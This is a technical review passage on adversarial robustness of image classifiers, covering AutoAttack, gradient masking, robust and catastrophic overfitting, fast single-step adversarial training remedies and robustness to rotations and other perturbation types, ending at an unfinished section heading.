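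The two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031, about 8/255, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its claims. The claims for cascade adversarial training, which uses multi-step examples from an earlier network, also held up, but they were much weaker. It kept about 15% accuracy against perturbations half that size, while PGD training kept over 70%.

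Thermometer encoding's inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The attack used in training had been too weak against the encoded network, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly found the same problem in the 13 later defences they broke in 2020. Many papers claimed that their defence and adversarial training were stronger together, but the combination was often weaker than adversarial training alone. This is the 2017 failure in another form, because a defence that weakens the attack during training keeps the network from training on the examples it needs.

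Almost all of the 13 defences had been tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Many of these tests reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the 13 defences, but no single attack would have broken them all, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

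Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. They chose four attacks that tend to fail in different circumstances, and an image counts as correctly classified only if none of them fools the network.

The first attack is PGD with an automatic step size. The step size starts at twice the budget so that the search covers the whole permitted region. At fixed checkpoints, the program halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point so far.

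The second attack uses the same steps with a different loss. Cross-entropy has a weakness that a defence can exploit, even by accident. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 10 and the next two classes 8 and 5. If it multiplied all its scores by 100, its predictions would stay the same, but the probability of the correct class would be so close to 1 that a computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein replace cross-entropy with a ratio of differences between scores:

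$$\frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{third}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the correct class's score, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest score among the other classes, and $s_{\text{first}}$ and $s_{\text{third}}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example, the ratio is (8 − 10)/(10 − 5) = −0.4 with or without the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes, one at a time.

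The third attack, called FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget.

The fourth is Square Attack, which needs only the target's scores. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a search that begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each stripe's colour values shifted up or down by the full budget. The search then picks a square at random, shifts each colour value in it up or down by the full budget, and checks the target's new scores. It keeps the change only if the correct class's lead has shrunk. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. With a budget of 0.05, this attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on essentially every ImageNet photograph the network had classified correctly, after an average of 73 queries.

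The table shows accuracy in per cent under each attack for the two networks of Mądry and colleagues and two defences from 2020. The k-winners defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch which outputs survive. Its inventors intended this to spoil the gradient.

| Network | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four |
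|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| PGD-trained, MNIST | 98.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| k-winners, CIFAR-10 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Defence by Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |

Tests using only the cross-entropy loss would have made the last defence look nearly invulnerable. The two PGD-trained networks scored only three points and one point below their previously reported figures. Several newer defences that had been reported to beat them turned out to be considerably less robust, and most of the strongest networks in the comparison used variations of PGD training.

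### Signs of gradient masking

A tester can often spot masking from the order in which attacks succeed. White-box attacks with many gradient steps should do best, so it is suspicious when transferred attacks beat them, as on ImageNet in 2017, or when query attacks do. Athalye and colleagues list other signs that the gradient is misleading:

- Single-step attacks beat multi-step ones.

- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
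- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker, or an unlimited one fails to bring accuracy down to zero.

The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network looks sound by these standards, since Square Attack fools it less often than any of the gradient attacks do. The MNIST network looks less sound, because Square Attack beats the gradient attacks by two points. The gap is much larger when the attacker's budget limits straight-line distance, which the network hadn't trained for. With a budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts left it with 36.0% accuracy, but Andriushchenko and colleagues got it down to 2.4% with a single run of Square Attack. Mądry and colleagues had relied on PGD when they reported good resistance to such changes.

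The cause may be how the MNIST network became robust. When Mądry and colleagues inspected its first layer, they found that it used only three of its 32 filters, each of which ignores any pixel darker than some threshold. This suits images of digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, because a small change to a dark pixel has no effect. But it also makes the gradient for those pixels zero, even when a larger change would have an effect.

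### How AutoAttack can mislead

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) showed in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* that gradient masking and randomness together can defeat AutoAttack. They placed a small image-cleaning network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only the new network, with a small learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. The new network barely altered the images. Yet on CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier that PGD had fooled every time now kept 88% accuracy under PGD and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Square Attack still reduced accuracy to 1%, so the full AutoAttack suite would have exposed the weakness at this stage.

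Then they combined three such models and chose one at random to answer each query. Square Attack compares the scores before and after each change, and the random choice made it impossible to separate the effect of the change from that of a switch between models. With classifiers adversarially trained at a budget of only 2/255, the combination scored 90.8% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 71.1% for the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at the time. But an attacker who knew the design could compute perturbations on the classifiers without their front ends and transfer them to the combination, which cut accuracy to 18.2%.

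These figures come from 500 test images, but the gap is far too large for sampling error to explain. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, and AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects one, though Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss. AutoAttack's version for randomised defences contains only gradient attacks, so it is least useful when masking and randomness occur together.

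The same study's results are somewhat reassuring about ordinary adversarial training. A small PGD-trained network without a front end kept 42% accuracy under PGD and 53% under an attack that had to estimate the gradient from queries. As expected, the attack with direct access to the gradient was more effective.

Another defence from 2024 classified noisy copies of each image at several resolutions and combined the predictions from many layers. It scored 62% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack without adversarial training. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) traced much of the defence's gradient masking to the rule that combined the predictions. They attacked a copy that used a plain average instead, then refined the resulting images against the real defence. On a sample of 100 images, accuracy fell to 4%. They write that, among defences supported by experiments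 rather than proof, only those based on adversarial training have not been broken.

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by rewarding correct guesses, and accuracy under PGD attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 5% to 56%. Adversarial examples computed on conventionally trained networks still fooled these classifiers, and Zou and colleagues conclude that the training makes adversarial examples harder to find by gradient but does not remove them. They also report that adding adversarial training improves resistance to transferred and query attacks. Because such combinations have a poor record, that result should be tested with an attack designed for this defense.

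### The move to ImageNet

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues found that training on multi-step examples added no robustness on ImageNet. Xie, Wu and colleagues made such training work on ImageNet in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018). They noticed that perturbations too faint to see in the image produce obvious noise in the network's internal activations, so they added layers that smooth those activations and trained the whole network adversarially.

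Their method kept 55.7% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, about twice the previous best of 27.9%. Under 2,000 steps, accuracy fell to 42.6%. The 13-point drop shows how much a ten-step test can overstate robustness, though the network still kept most of its accuracy. The method also won a 2018 competition with 50.6% accuracy against 48 previously unseen attackers, about ten points ahead of the runner-up.

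On ImageNet, another adversarially trained network in Croce and Hein's comparison classified 63.4% of clean images correctly, but only 27.6% under AutoAttack, a stricter test, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

### Robust overfitting

Multi-step adversarial training can lead to overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that as training continues, a network's robust error, the share of attacked images it gets wrong, keeps falling on the training set but starts to rise on the test set. This robust overfitting is gradual, unlike the sudden collapse that single-step training can suffer. Ordinary networks usually do no worse on new images even if training continues long after they have fitted the training set.

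The table gives robust test error under L-infinity attacks, in per cent, at its lowest point and at the end of training. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Budget | Lowest | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

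On CIFAR-10, error under attack was lowest just after the training program first reduced the size of its parameter updates, about halfway through. Stopping there gave plain PGD training an error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% of TRADES, a later method that had seemed a clear advance. TRADES had also relied on stopping early, and its error rose to 50.6% when training ran to the end. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 had therefore come from choosing when to stop. Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose the stopping point, which makes the lowest error figures slightly optimistic. But one of their networks later kept 53.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, nine points more than Mądry and colleagues' network.

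Larger networks also overfitted, as did networks trained with the usual remedies, such as penalties on large weights or random alterations to the images. None of these remedies worked better than stopping training early. Adding unlabelled images sometimes did, but the results varied widely from one pass through the data to the next.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, attribute this to the loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help a network tell a car from a frog, even under attack, but they also raise the score for "truck", which the training loss penalises when the label is only "car". Early in training, the benefit outweighs the penalty. Once the loss is low, dropping the shared features is one of the few ways left to reduce it further, so the network comes to depend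 on details specific to one class, such as the shape of a car's roof.

To test this, they calculated how much each internal feature contributed to the correct class's score, averaged the contributions over each class's attacked images, and compared the averages between classes. The overlap grew until the network was at its most robust, after 108 of 200 passes through the data, and then shrank. The pattern held for several datasets and architectures. It also fits the fact that softer labels, which assign some probability to similar classes, reduce robust overfitting. When another trained network supplied the labels, the overlap hardly changed between the most robust point and the end of training. The evidence is mostly correlational, so the loss of shared features could be a cause or a symptom of overfitting.

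Robust overfitting isn't mathematically inevitable. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that large networks exist that fit their adversarial training examples almost perfectly and still do well on new ones, provided the classes are far enough apart for the attack budget. However, they construct these networks by hand and don't show that training would find them. In their analysis, some gap between robust accuracy on training and test images is unavoidable.

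### Protection within the budget

PGD training gives lasting protection against attackers who stay within the perturbation budget used in training. These attackers fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network almost every time, but a PGD-trained one only a little more than half the time. Knowing the network's parameters or using another network's gradient no longer gives them an easy attack that the original tests missed. Beyond the training budget, the protection can end abruptly. The MNIST network's accuracy, for example, drops sharply soon after the perturbation exceeds 0.3.

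Even within the budget, attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, but a proof can give a lower limit. The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's comparison was trained to make such proofs possible. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, and a formal calculation guarantees at least 93.32%, so no future attack within the budget can lower that accuracy by more than 0.64 points. The PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues had no such guarantee, and in 2020 the methods that offered one could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

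## Can cheap single-step training be made to work?

Single-step training can work, but without safeguards a network can lose nearly all its robustness in one pass through the data. Settings that prevent this on one dataset can fail on another. On CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255, the best single-step methods now come within about half a percentage point of multi-step training in less than half the time.

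### The reversal of 2020

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues tried to fix single-step training by using examples from R+FGSM, their attack with a random first step. Their MNIST network had only 18.0% accuracy under PGD. Three years later, in *Fast is better than free*, Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter reported that a very similar recipe worked almost as well as PGD training. With a budget of 0.3, their MNIST network had 88.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 89.9% for a network trained on PGD examples.

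Gradient masking can't explain this result. At a smaller budget of 0.1, Wong and colleagues calculated the exact share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within that budget. It was 96.8% for single-step training and 96.7% for PGD training.

The two recipes differ in the size of their steps. Both steps of R+FGSM are exactly half the budget, so each pixel ends up changed by $-\epsilon$, 0 or $\epsilon$, and never by anything in between. Wong and colleagues instead drew the starting change $\eta$ uniformly from the whole permitted range and took a longer gradient step, clipping the result back into the budget:

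$$\delta = \Pi_\epsilon\left(\eta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\right)\right), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon, \epsilon)$$

They tried every combination of the two changes on MNIST, with ten runs of each. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy under PGD, in per cent.

| Random start | Gradient step | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
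| Exactly ±0.15 | 0.15 | 34.6 ± 36.1 |
| Exactly ±0.15 | 0.30 | 26.5 ± 32.5 |
| Anywhere up to ±0.30 | 0.15 | 72.9 ± 10.4 |
| Anywhere up to ±0.30 | 0.30 | 86.2 ± 0.8 |

The top row shows the 2017 recipe. Its standard deviation is larger than its average, so some runs must have become fairly robust while others failed. The original 18.0% may therefore be partly due to bad luck.

On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training ended with 0% accuracy under PGD. A random start raised this to 44.0%, and lengthening the gradient step from 8/255 to 10/255 raised it further to 46.1%, but a step of 16/255 brought it back to 0%. Wong and colleagues also ran a short PGD attack on one batch of training images after each pass through the data, and stopped training when accuracy under this attack suddenly dropped. Early stopping raised the PGD accuracy of plain FGSM training to 38.9%, but lowered its accuracy on clean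 images from 85.2% to 71.1%.

Their fast CIFAR-10 training took six minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy, compared with the 80 hours reported for earlier PGD training. Much of the speedup came from general techniques, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. With the same techniques, PGD training reached 45% in 17 minutes and 50.7% when run for longer.

### Catastrophic overfitting

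Wong and colleagues called the sudden failure catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked it in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. For about 22 passes through the data, the network was robust, and PGD found losses at most 5% higher than FGSM did. Then, within a single pass, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had reached the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues described, in which the training attack no longer finds the harmful perturbations.

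To see what had changed, they measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the loss is perfectly linear across that region. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at an image was nearly unrelated in direction to the gradients at nearby points.

The same collapse happened in a network with one layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, no individual filters were found to be responsible for the collapse.

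Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps because it gives the network more varied examples, including changes smaller than the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every pixel pushed to the edge of its budget. The network kept 50.6% accuracy, against 50.5% with ordinary PGD training, so this variety wasn't essential.

They proposed that the random start helps because it makes perturbations smaller. For a gradient step $\alpha$ between 0 and $2\epsilon$, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

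$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

With a random start, $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 10$, the typical perturbation size is about 7.1, all in units of 1/255. FGSM is more reliable with smaller perturbations because a straight line approximates the loss better over a shorter distance. If that is the whole benefit of the random start, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do equally well. With early stopping, it reached 45.4% robust accuracy, against 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with a plain step of 8/255.

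A random start only raises the perturbation budget at which training collapses. In tests, it raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero. Training on two PGD steps also collapsed, though at larger budgets.

### Aligning the gradients

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss whenever nearby gradients disagree:

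$$\lambda \; \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\right)\right]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where a small dent in the loss made FGSM step in the wrong direction, the slope at the image has the opposite sign from the slope at nine-tenths of the points within the budget. The average inside the brackets is therefore 1.8 out of a possible 2, so the dent now adds to the training loss.

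GradAlign prevented collapse in their CIFAR-10 tests even at 32/255. It makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM because it requires differentiating a quantity computed from gradients. However, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that training with GradAlign collapsed in all three of their runs at 16/255, so its protection may depend on the training settings.

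### More noise and no clipping

*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) introduced N-FGSM, a remedy that needs less computation. It treats the noise as a change to the training image rather than as part of the attack. The method adds uniform noise of up to twice the budget, takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image, and does not clip the result back towards the original.

Clipping can cancel the effect of the gradient step. Suppose the budget is 8, the noise moves a pixel up by 12, and the gradient step adds another 8. Clipping reduces the total change from 20 to 8, the same result as clipping the noise alone. Stronger noise makes this happen more often, so the adversarial example becomes closer to an image with only random noise added. De Jorge and colleagues found that clipping substantially reduced robustness at 8/255, and that larger budgets needed more noise to prevent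 collapse.

N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign's robustness with about a third of the computation. Its perturbations are larger on average than those of the earlier method, yet training stays stable, which is evidence against the idea that a random start works by shrinking perturbations. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss around each image, and their plots of the loss after training look much like GradAlign's. Smaller steps and stronger noise may both work by keeping FGSM accurate.

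### Penalising different answers

Other methods penalise the network for responding differently to an image and its adversarial version. If $f(x)$ is the list of class scores, the simplest penalty is

$$\beta \, \|f(x + \delta) - f(x)\|_2^2$$

After a collapse, the network often classifies FGSM images better than clean ones, so it must be treating the two differently. The penalty increases the training loss when this happens, and it also discourages rapid changes in the scores along the direction of the attack. A variant called NuAT penalizes a whole batch at once, using the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values) of the differences in scores.

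Whether training collapses can depend on which images the penalty compares. FGSM-MEP penalizes differences between the network's scores on the adversarial image and its scores on the attack's starting point, which is already altered. It collapsed in all three runs that Zhao and colleagues report at 16/255. When they replaced its penalty with one that compares adversarial images with clean ones, all three runs stayed stable.

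### Watching for trouble

Training programs can also respond to a collapse as it happens. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a method that tests the network on a batch of validation images every 20 training batches and switches briefly to PGD training if the network has lost its robustness.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, look for an earlier warning by comparing the gradient that produced the adversarial example with the gradient at that example, which the program computes anyway when it updates the parameters. In one CIFAR-10 run, the similarity between the two gradients began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged. Their method uses a related measurement to shorten the attack's steps when the loss is curved, and it also varies the step size from pixel to pixel.

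They also tested how well remedies carry over to other data. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, networks trained with N-FGSM kept 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.5% for those trained with SORA. Tuning the older methods didn't help much, because settings that worked on PathMNIST did badly on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

### A comparison on equal terms

Papers on single-step training have used different networks, training schedules and data. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, April 2026) reimplemented about 20 methods, using the same networks, schedules and data for each. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 at 8/255, averaged over three runs. Accuracies are percentages, and those for AutoAttack include standard deviations. LIET removes information about the label from the training attack. ELLE is related to GradAlign but needs less computation, and it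 encourages a linear loss.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2 | 37.3 ± 0.3 | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7 | 43.1 ± 5.3 | 32 |
| ELLE | 77.8 | 32.5 ± 25.3 | 49 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6 | 47.8 ± 0.4 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4 | 48.0 ± 0.6 | 94 |
| LIET | 80.7 | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 43 |
| NuAT | 81.0 | 50.1 ± 0.2 | 49 |
| PGD | 85.4 | 44.3 ± 0.1 | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4 | 50.5 ± 0.2 | 117 |

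Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training and uses that average as the final network. Pan and Yao write that they applied it to every method, yet they list PGD training both with and without it. The fairer comparison for the single-step methods is therefore with PGD training with weight averaging, which scores 50.5% in the last row. LIET and NuAT come within half a percentage point of that, and each takes less than half the time.

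Testing only with PGD, a weaker attack, would have put LIET, the single-step method, ahead. Under 50 steps of PGD, LIET scored 56.0%, compared with 54.2% for averaged PGD training.

Plain FGSM gets a respectable score of 37.3% despite collapsing, because the benchmark tests the saved copy of the network with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images. A run can therefore lose all its robustness and still be scored on an earlier copy. This is a sensible way to choose a network to use, but it means the final score is little evidence of whether training was stable.

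Selection can fail too. ELLE's average and spread would be consistent with two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. But under 50-step PGD its average was 47.2%, with a spread of only 8.8 points, so the failed run probably still looked fairly robust to the kind of attack the benchmark uses for selection.

NuAT's results also depend heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-100 it averaged 14.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 26.6% for LIET and 26.9% for averaged PGD training. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it scored 10.2%, against 19.9% for LIET and 19.8% for averaged PGD training.

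### A drift that the training loss doesn't register

Chao Pan, one of the benchmark's two creators, then studied what happens to the parameters during a collapse in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026). In one plain FGSM run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the data. Frequent snapshots from a repeat of the run showed that the main drop took only 75 batches. In another set of snapshots, taken 100 batches apart, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

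The running average of the parameters, $\bar{w}$, kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout. Each training step moves this average only 0.05% of the way to the current parameters, $w$, so after 75 batches the new parameters make up less than 4% of the average.

Pan used the average to test whether the training loss could have stopped the collapse. He moved in a straight line from the average to the current parameters,

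$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. For pairs of snapshots taken after the collapse, the journey destroyed 69–77% of the robustness under PGD. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, and it was no better at the end than at the start.

Gradient descent corrects a change in the parameters only if the change raises the loss. The loss is nearly flat along this direction, so Pan argues that random variation between batches can move the network out of the robust region without gradient descent correcting it. The argument is informal, and it doesn't fully explain plain FGSM training, where Pan finds that the drift has a consistent direction and eventually moves the average too.

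### Resetting to the average

Pan's remedy replaces the current parameters with their running average when the network's validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best. In healthy runs the drop never exceeded 6.5 points, and in every observed collapse it was at least 9.6 points by the first abnormal pass. The average also deteriorates if the reset is delayed. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of ten delayed the reset by one pass and led to an accuracy of 7.9%.

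The resets protect a training method that combines the squared penalty on differences in scores with the nuclear-norm penalty. Without resets, two of its four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With resets, none of the four collapsed, and their average accuracy was 50.45%, essentially the same as averaged PGD training. The method takes about half as long as PGD training, but somewhat longer than the fastest single-step methods.

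Only one of those four runs triggered a reset. One of the other three used a random seed that had collapsed without the safeguard, yet it finished safely without a reset, so chance must have played a part. Pan notes that adding extra measurements also changes which seeds collapse. In a separate, more convincing control, resetting the vulnerable run at a fixed point, with no detector, brought it to 50.0%, so returning to the average can rescue a network.

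Four successful runs are also too few to rule out frequent failures, since Pan calculates that they are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the method reached 27.2% and 20.5%, slightly above averaged PGD training. No resets occurred in those runs, and the gains came from adjusting the penalties, which needed different weights on each dataset.

Resets can't make plain FGSM training work, because its average drifts too. They also help only if the validation test detects the problem, and in one collapsed run validation accuracy stayed high while robustness on test images disappeared.

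### The comparison with a backdoor

Zhao and colleagues explain the collapse differently, by comparing it to a backdoor attack. In such an attack, someone hides a pattern, called a trigger, in the training data so that the network associates it with a particular label. The network then behaves normally until the trigger appears. Zhao and colleagues propose that FGSM perturbations become weak triggers during single-step training, with one part of the network recognising the object and another reading the label from the perturbation, much as in label leaking.

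To test this, Zhao and colleagues averaged the FGSM perturbations for each class and added a term to the training loss that pushed new perturbations away from their class average. At 16/255, ordinary single-step training with a random start ended with 0% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 34.0% when the extra term was included. Class-specific patterns therefore seem to contribute to the collapse, although making perturbations more varied could help for other reasons. The perturbations for different classes also overlapped more after a collapse than before, which fits this explanation less well, so they have to argue that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation.

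Methods for removing backdoors gave mixed results. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images for one pass restored stable training for a time, but the collapse tended to return. Zhao and colleagues had more lasting success after noticing that collapsed networks contained a few unusually large weights. They penalised each weight $w$ in a convolutional layer by

$$\exp\left(\frac{|w - \bar{w}_l|}{\bar{w}_l + 10^{-5}} - 10\right)|w - \bar{w}_l|$$

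where $\bar{w}_l$ is the average absolute weight in the layer. A weight that differs from this average by twice its value gets a multiplier of about 0.0003, and one that differs by 12 times its value gets about 7.4, so the penalty leaves ordinary weights almost alone. All three runs at 16/255 remained stable, with 15.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the penalty to FGSM-MEP brought the figure to 22.2%. An ordinary penalty on large weights didn't prevent the collapse.

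Both accounts could be right, since the backdoor account describes what the network learns and Pan's describes why training fails to undo it. But they differ on where the damage lies. If the backdoor is a separate pathway built from a few outlying weights, it should be easy to remove, as it was in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network. Pan restored the 20% of weight arrays that had changed most to their pre-collapse values, and accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network. This suggests that the damage is spread across many layers. However, the experiments used different budgets and training attacks, and nobody has yet run both tests on the same collapsed network.

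## Does robustness carry over to changes left out of training?

Robustness carries over only partly. A network trained against one kind of perturbation usually resists similar ones better than an ordinary network does, but a small rotation can still fool it almost every time. Training on several kinds at once helps, though the network then resists each kind less well than one trained on that kind alone.

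### Rotated digits and rounded pixels

Tramèr and colleagues tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD. That network keeps about 89% accuracy when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.3. They rotated each digit by 20 degrees, which alone caused less than 5% error, and then ran a multi-step version of FGSM. Accuracy fell to 65%. When they also flipped five random pixels per image, it fell below 50%.

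A much simpler network gave nearly the same results without any adversarial training. It rounded every pixel to black or white and passed the image to an ordinary classifier. Its error rate was at most 11.4% under a white-box multi-step attack with a budget of 0.3, but the rotations and flipped pixels hurt it as badly as they hurt the adversarially trained network.

Rounding works because MNIST images contain little grey. In an average image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7, and rounding undoes both changes. Only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the threshold at 0.5, and these make up only 6% of an average image, or about 47 of its 784 pixels.

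A flipped pixel changes by a full 1, so rounding preserves the change. Rotation may hurt because it blends neighbouring pixels, which creates more greys along the edges of the strokes. The PGD-trained network ignores dark pixels, which works much like rounding, so much of its robustness depends on MNIST's pixels being nearly all black or white, unlike those in colour photographs.

### Networks trained for a single norm

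An L-infinity budget of 0.3 rules out large changes to a few pixels, even if a person would hardly mind them. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit and searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$c \cdot f(x') + \beta\,\|x' - x\|_1 + \|x' - x\|_2^2$$

Here $f$ is low when the surrogate makes the desired mistake with enough confidence, and the L1 term favours changing few pixels. They computed the examples on three ordinary networks and transferred them to the PGD-trained one. At a low confidence setting, 39.9% of the examples fooled it, with an average total change equal to turning 19 pixels from black to white. At a higher setting, 94.5% did, with a total change equal to turning 34 pixels from black to white.

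PGD examples transferred just as well only with a budget of 0.8 and a total change of about 270. Sharma and Chen compared sample images and judged their own to be much less distorted. The comparison shows that L-infinity is a poor measure of what people notice, although changes equivalent to 34 pixels are not subtle on so small an image.

Sharma and Chen also retrained the network with larger budgets. At 0.3 it had 91.1% accuracy under attack, but at 0.4 both clean and robust accuracy fell to 11.35%. That is exactly the share of ones in the MNIST test set, so the network had probably begun to label every image "1". They thought this understandable because such large changes are so visible. Yet rounding would still protect most pixels at 0.4, so there was probably a fairly robust solution that training failed to find.

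Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found that changes as small as those that fool undefended networks also fool the PGD-trained network, whether measured by L2 or by L0, which counts the altered pixels. Some of their attacks use only the predicted label, so gradient masking can't stop them. One of these adds random black and white pixels until the network makes a mistake, then restores the original pixels one at a time for as long as the mistake persists.

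Even within L-infinity, the defence that looks best can depend on the budget. At a budget of 0.3, the PGD-trained network did better than one of Schott and colleagues' own defences, which also rounds its inputs, but at 0.35 it did worse.

### Rotations and shifts

Rotating an image slightly changes most of its pixel values, so the rotated image can be far from the original in any of these norms while looking almost the same to a person. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width or height. They tried 775 combinations on each image and counted the image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

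Attacks that rotate or shift an image need no gradients, and gradients are little help in finding the most damaging ones. The loss rises and falls many times as the image turns or moves, so an attack that climbs from one starting point often stops at a minor peak. This also makes adversarial training harder, because there is no efficient way to find the worst rotation for each image. Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each training image and trained on the worst, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. Their best ImageNet method reached 56% accuracy under the full search, compared with 34% for training with random rotations and shifts.

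Training against pixel changes gives almost no protection against small rotations and shifts. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained an MNIST network that kept 91.4% accuracy under L-infinity attacks but only 0.2% under small rotations and shifts. A CIFAR-10 network trained against pixel changes of up to 4/255 kept about 9% accuracy under rotations and shifts, compared with 6% for an ordinary network.

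### A case where two kinds of robustness conflict

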